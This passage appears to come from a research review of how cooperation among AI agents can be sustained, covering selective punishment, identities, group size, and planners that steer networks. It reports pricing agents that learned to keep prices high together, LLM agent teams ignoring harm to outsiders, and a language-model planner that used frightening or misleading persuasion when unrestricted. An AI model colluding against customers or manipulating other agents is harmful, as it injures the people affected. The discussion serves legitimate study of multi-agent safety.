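An agent that must treat all its partners alike can't punish a cheat without also harming partners who have done nothing wrong, and they may then help less too. In the model of Reiter and colleagues, such spillovers let a single defector destroy cooperation among tit-for-tat players. If the agent keeps helping everyone, it invites exploitation, as the planner's partner did above by making up for the missing work. A selective agent can punish only the cheat, and it doesn't need a central authority to do so, which is useful when agents belong to different owners. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, and that legal contracts work because each party accepts a penalty for breaking them.

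However, the same behaviour can hold a cartel together. Tran and Yu's agents learned to match price cuts from a rival that undercut them, which looks like reasonable self-defence. When two copies of such an agent met, this habit could keep prices high for customers. An agent may not be able to tell whether it is resisting exploitation or punishing a rival for competing honestly. Selective agents can also shut out others that would cooperate if given the chance, as happened to some former defectors in Sohn and colleagues' experiment. If agents judge each other on little evidence, one mistake or a poor description could also get an agent shut out. Outside rules and courts can deal with some cheats without requiring every agent to retaliate.

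The case for selective cooperation is strongest when only the partners bear the consequences. If two agents share computing time and one stops contributing, the other can stop too without harming anyone else. If the agents sell to the same customers, a regulator may have reason to worry about a rule that protects each from the other's price cuts, because it could harm those customers.

### What researchers have tested, and on whom

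**Lasting identities** let agents remember who helped them, though they can also help colluders recognise each other. In one experiment with a shared resource, groups of people succeeded when they could recognise each other and failed when they were anonymous. For AI agents, a lasting name is useful only if the agent behaves consistently. After a model update, an agent's record may no longer describe how it behaves, so its identity should also show when the model has changed.

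**Small, stable groups** give partners more opportunities to repay each other. But Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, used models and an experiment with people to show that repeated interaction alone doesn't reliably support cooperation. Small groups may also help agents collude, since two or three sellers in the pricing experiments kept prices much higher than five did.

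**Support for first contacts** has worked on a large scale in BitTorrent, where random uploads give newcomers something to trade, but these uploads also attract cheats who use many identities. When contributions are complements, it might be safer for both agents to make a small contribution at the same time, which is enough to start cooperation in Baumann's model. This result is theoretical, though, and language models that respond weakly to their partners might not go on to cooperate more.

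**Limits on concentration** could stop one agent from collecting most of the links, but the right limit is hard to choose. With the 2010 model's example values, five agents have a total payoff of about 21 in a star and about 25 in a ring, so a limit of two links per agent would help if it turned the star into a ring. The same limit would reduce the payoff of four agents who all work with each other from 6.16 each to at most 4.93. These calculations use one set of values, so they don't show what limit would suit real agents.

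Direct evidence from language-model teams supports **assigning clear responsibility for protecting outsiders**. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often ignored harm outside their own part of the task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Teams behaved about as safely as single agents when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one programmer had the authority to fix any safety problem. These agents shared a goal, so the same arrangement might fail among agents with competing owners.

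**A planner that recommends links** has helped people cooperate. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to suggest which links in a group to add or remove. They tested it on 208 people who played a cooperation game for real money. By the end, people in groups with the planner cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent among 176 people in fixed networks. The planner encouraged defectors to cooperate by moving them into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier strategies had separated them from cooperators.

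The result suggests that a group can sometimes deal with defectors without excluding them. It may not apply to language models, since the Llama 4 agents described earlier responded to cooperative neighbours differently from how people did.

A planner also needs limits. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 80 agents and a language-model planner that sent them persuasive messages. Cooperation started at about 65 per cent. It rose to 87 per cent when the planner could send any message, but only to 77 per cent when rules banned frightening or misleading messages and limited their intensity. Without these rules, the planner always targeted the best-connected agents. They report that agents also had less autonomy without the rules, but their formula lowers autonomy whenever agents receive more persuasion, so this result follows from the definition.

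A temporary planner may be enough when agents only need help starting to cooperate, but not when each would still gain by defecting. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a planner gave learning agents extra rewards and penalties until they cooperated. Mutual cooperation was then stable in the stag hunt, but in some other games the planner had to keep intervening occasionally.
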